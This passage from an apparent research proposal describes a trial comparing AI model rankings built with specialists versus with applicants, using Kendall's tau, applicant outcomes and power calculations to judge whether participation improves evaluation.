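Any revision will change some models' ranks, so the effect of participation has to be judged by comparing the two groups of teams. Suppose Kendall's tau between draft and final rankings averages 0.85 for teams that worked with specialists and 0.60 for teams that worked with applicants. About 7.5% of model pairs would then have changed places in the specialists' group and 20% in the applicants' group. This would show that participation changed the rankings. To find out whether it improved them, the organisers would take pairs of models that changed places and test which model in each pair gave new applicants better help.

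The design also deals with the other explanations for what happened after Gender Shades. Every engineer starts from the same model, so general progress can't favour either group. The results stay private, so nobody acts out of fear of bad publicity. Because the final measure is what happens to new applicants, engineers gain nothing by training a model to pass a particular set of questions.

The trial's main weakness is its small size. With ten teams in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 times the usual spread (standard deviation) between teams. With forty teams in total, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 times that spread. A funder could first compare the content and the rankings, which are fairly cheap to measure, and pay for the engineers and the user trial only if those differed.

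If working with specialists turned out to be just as effective, the remaining reason to involve applicants would be their right to a say.
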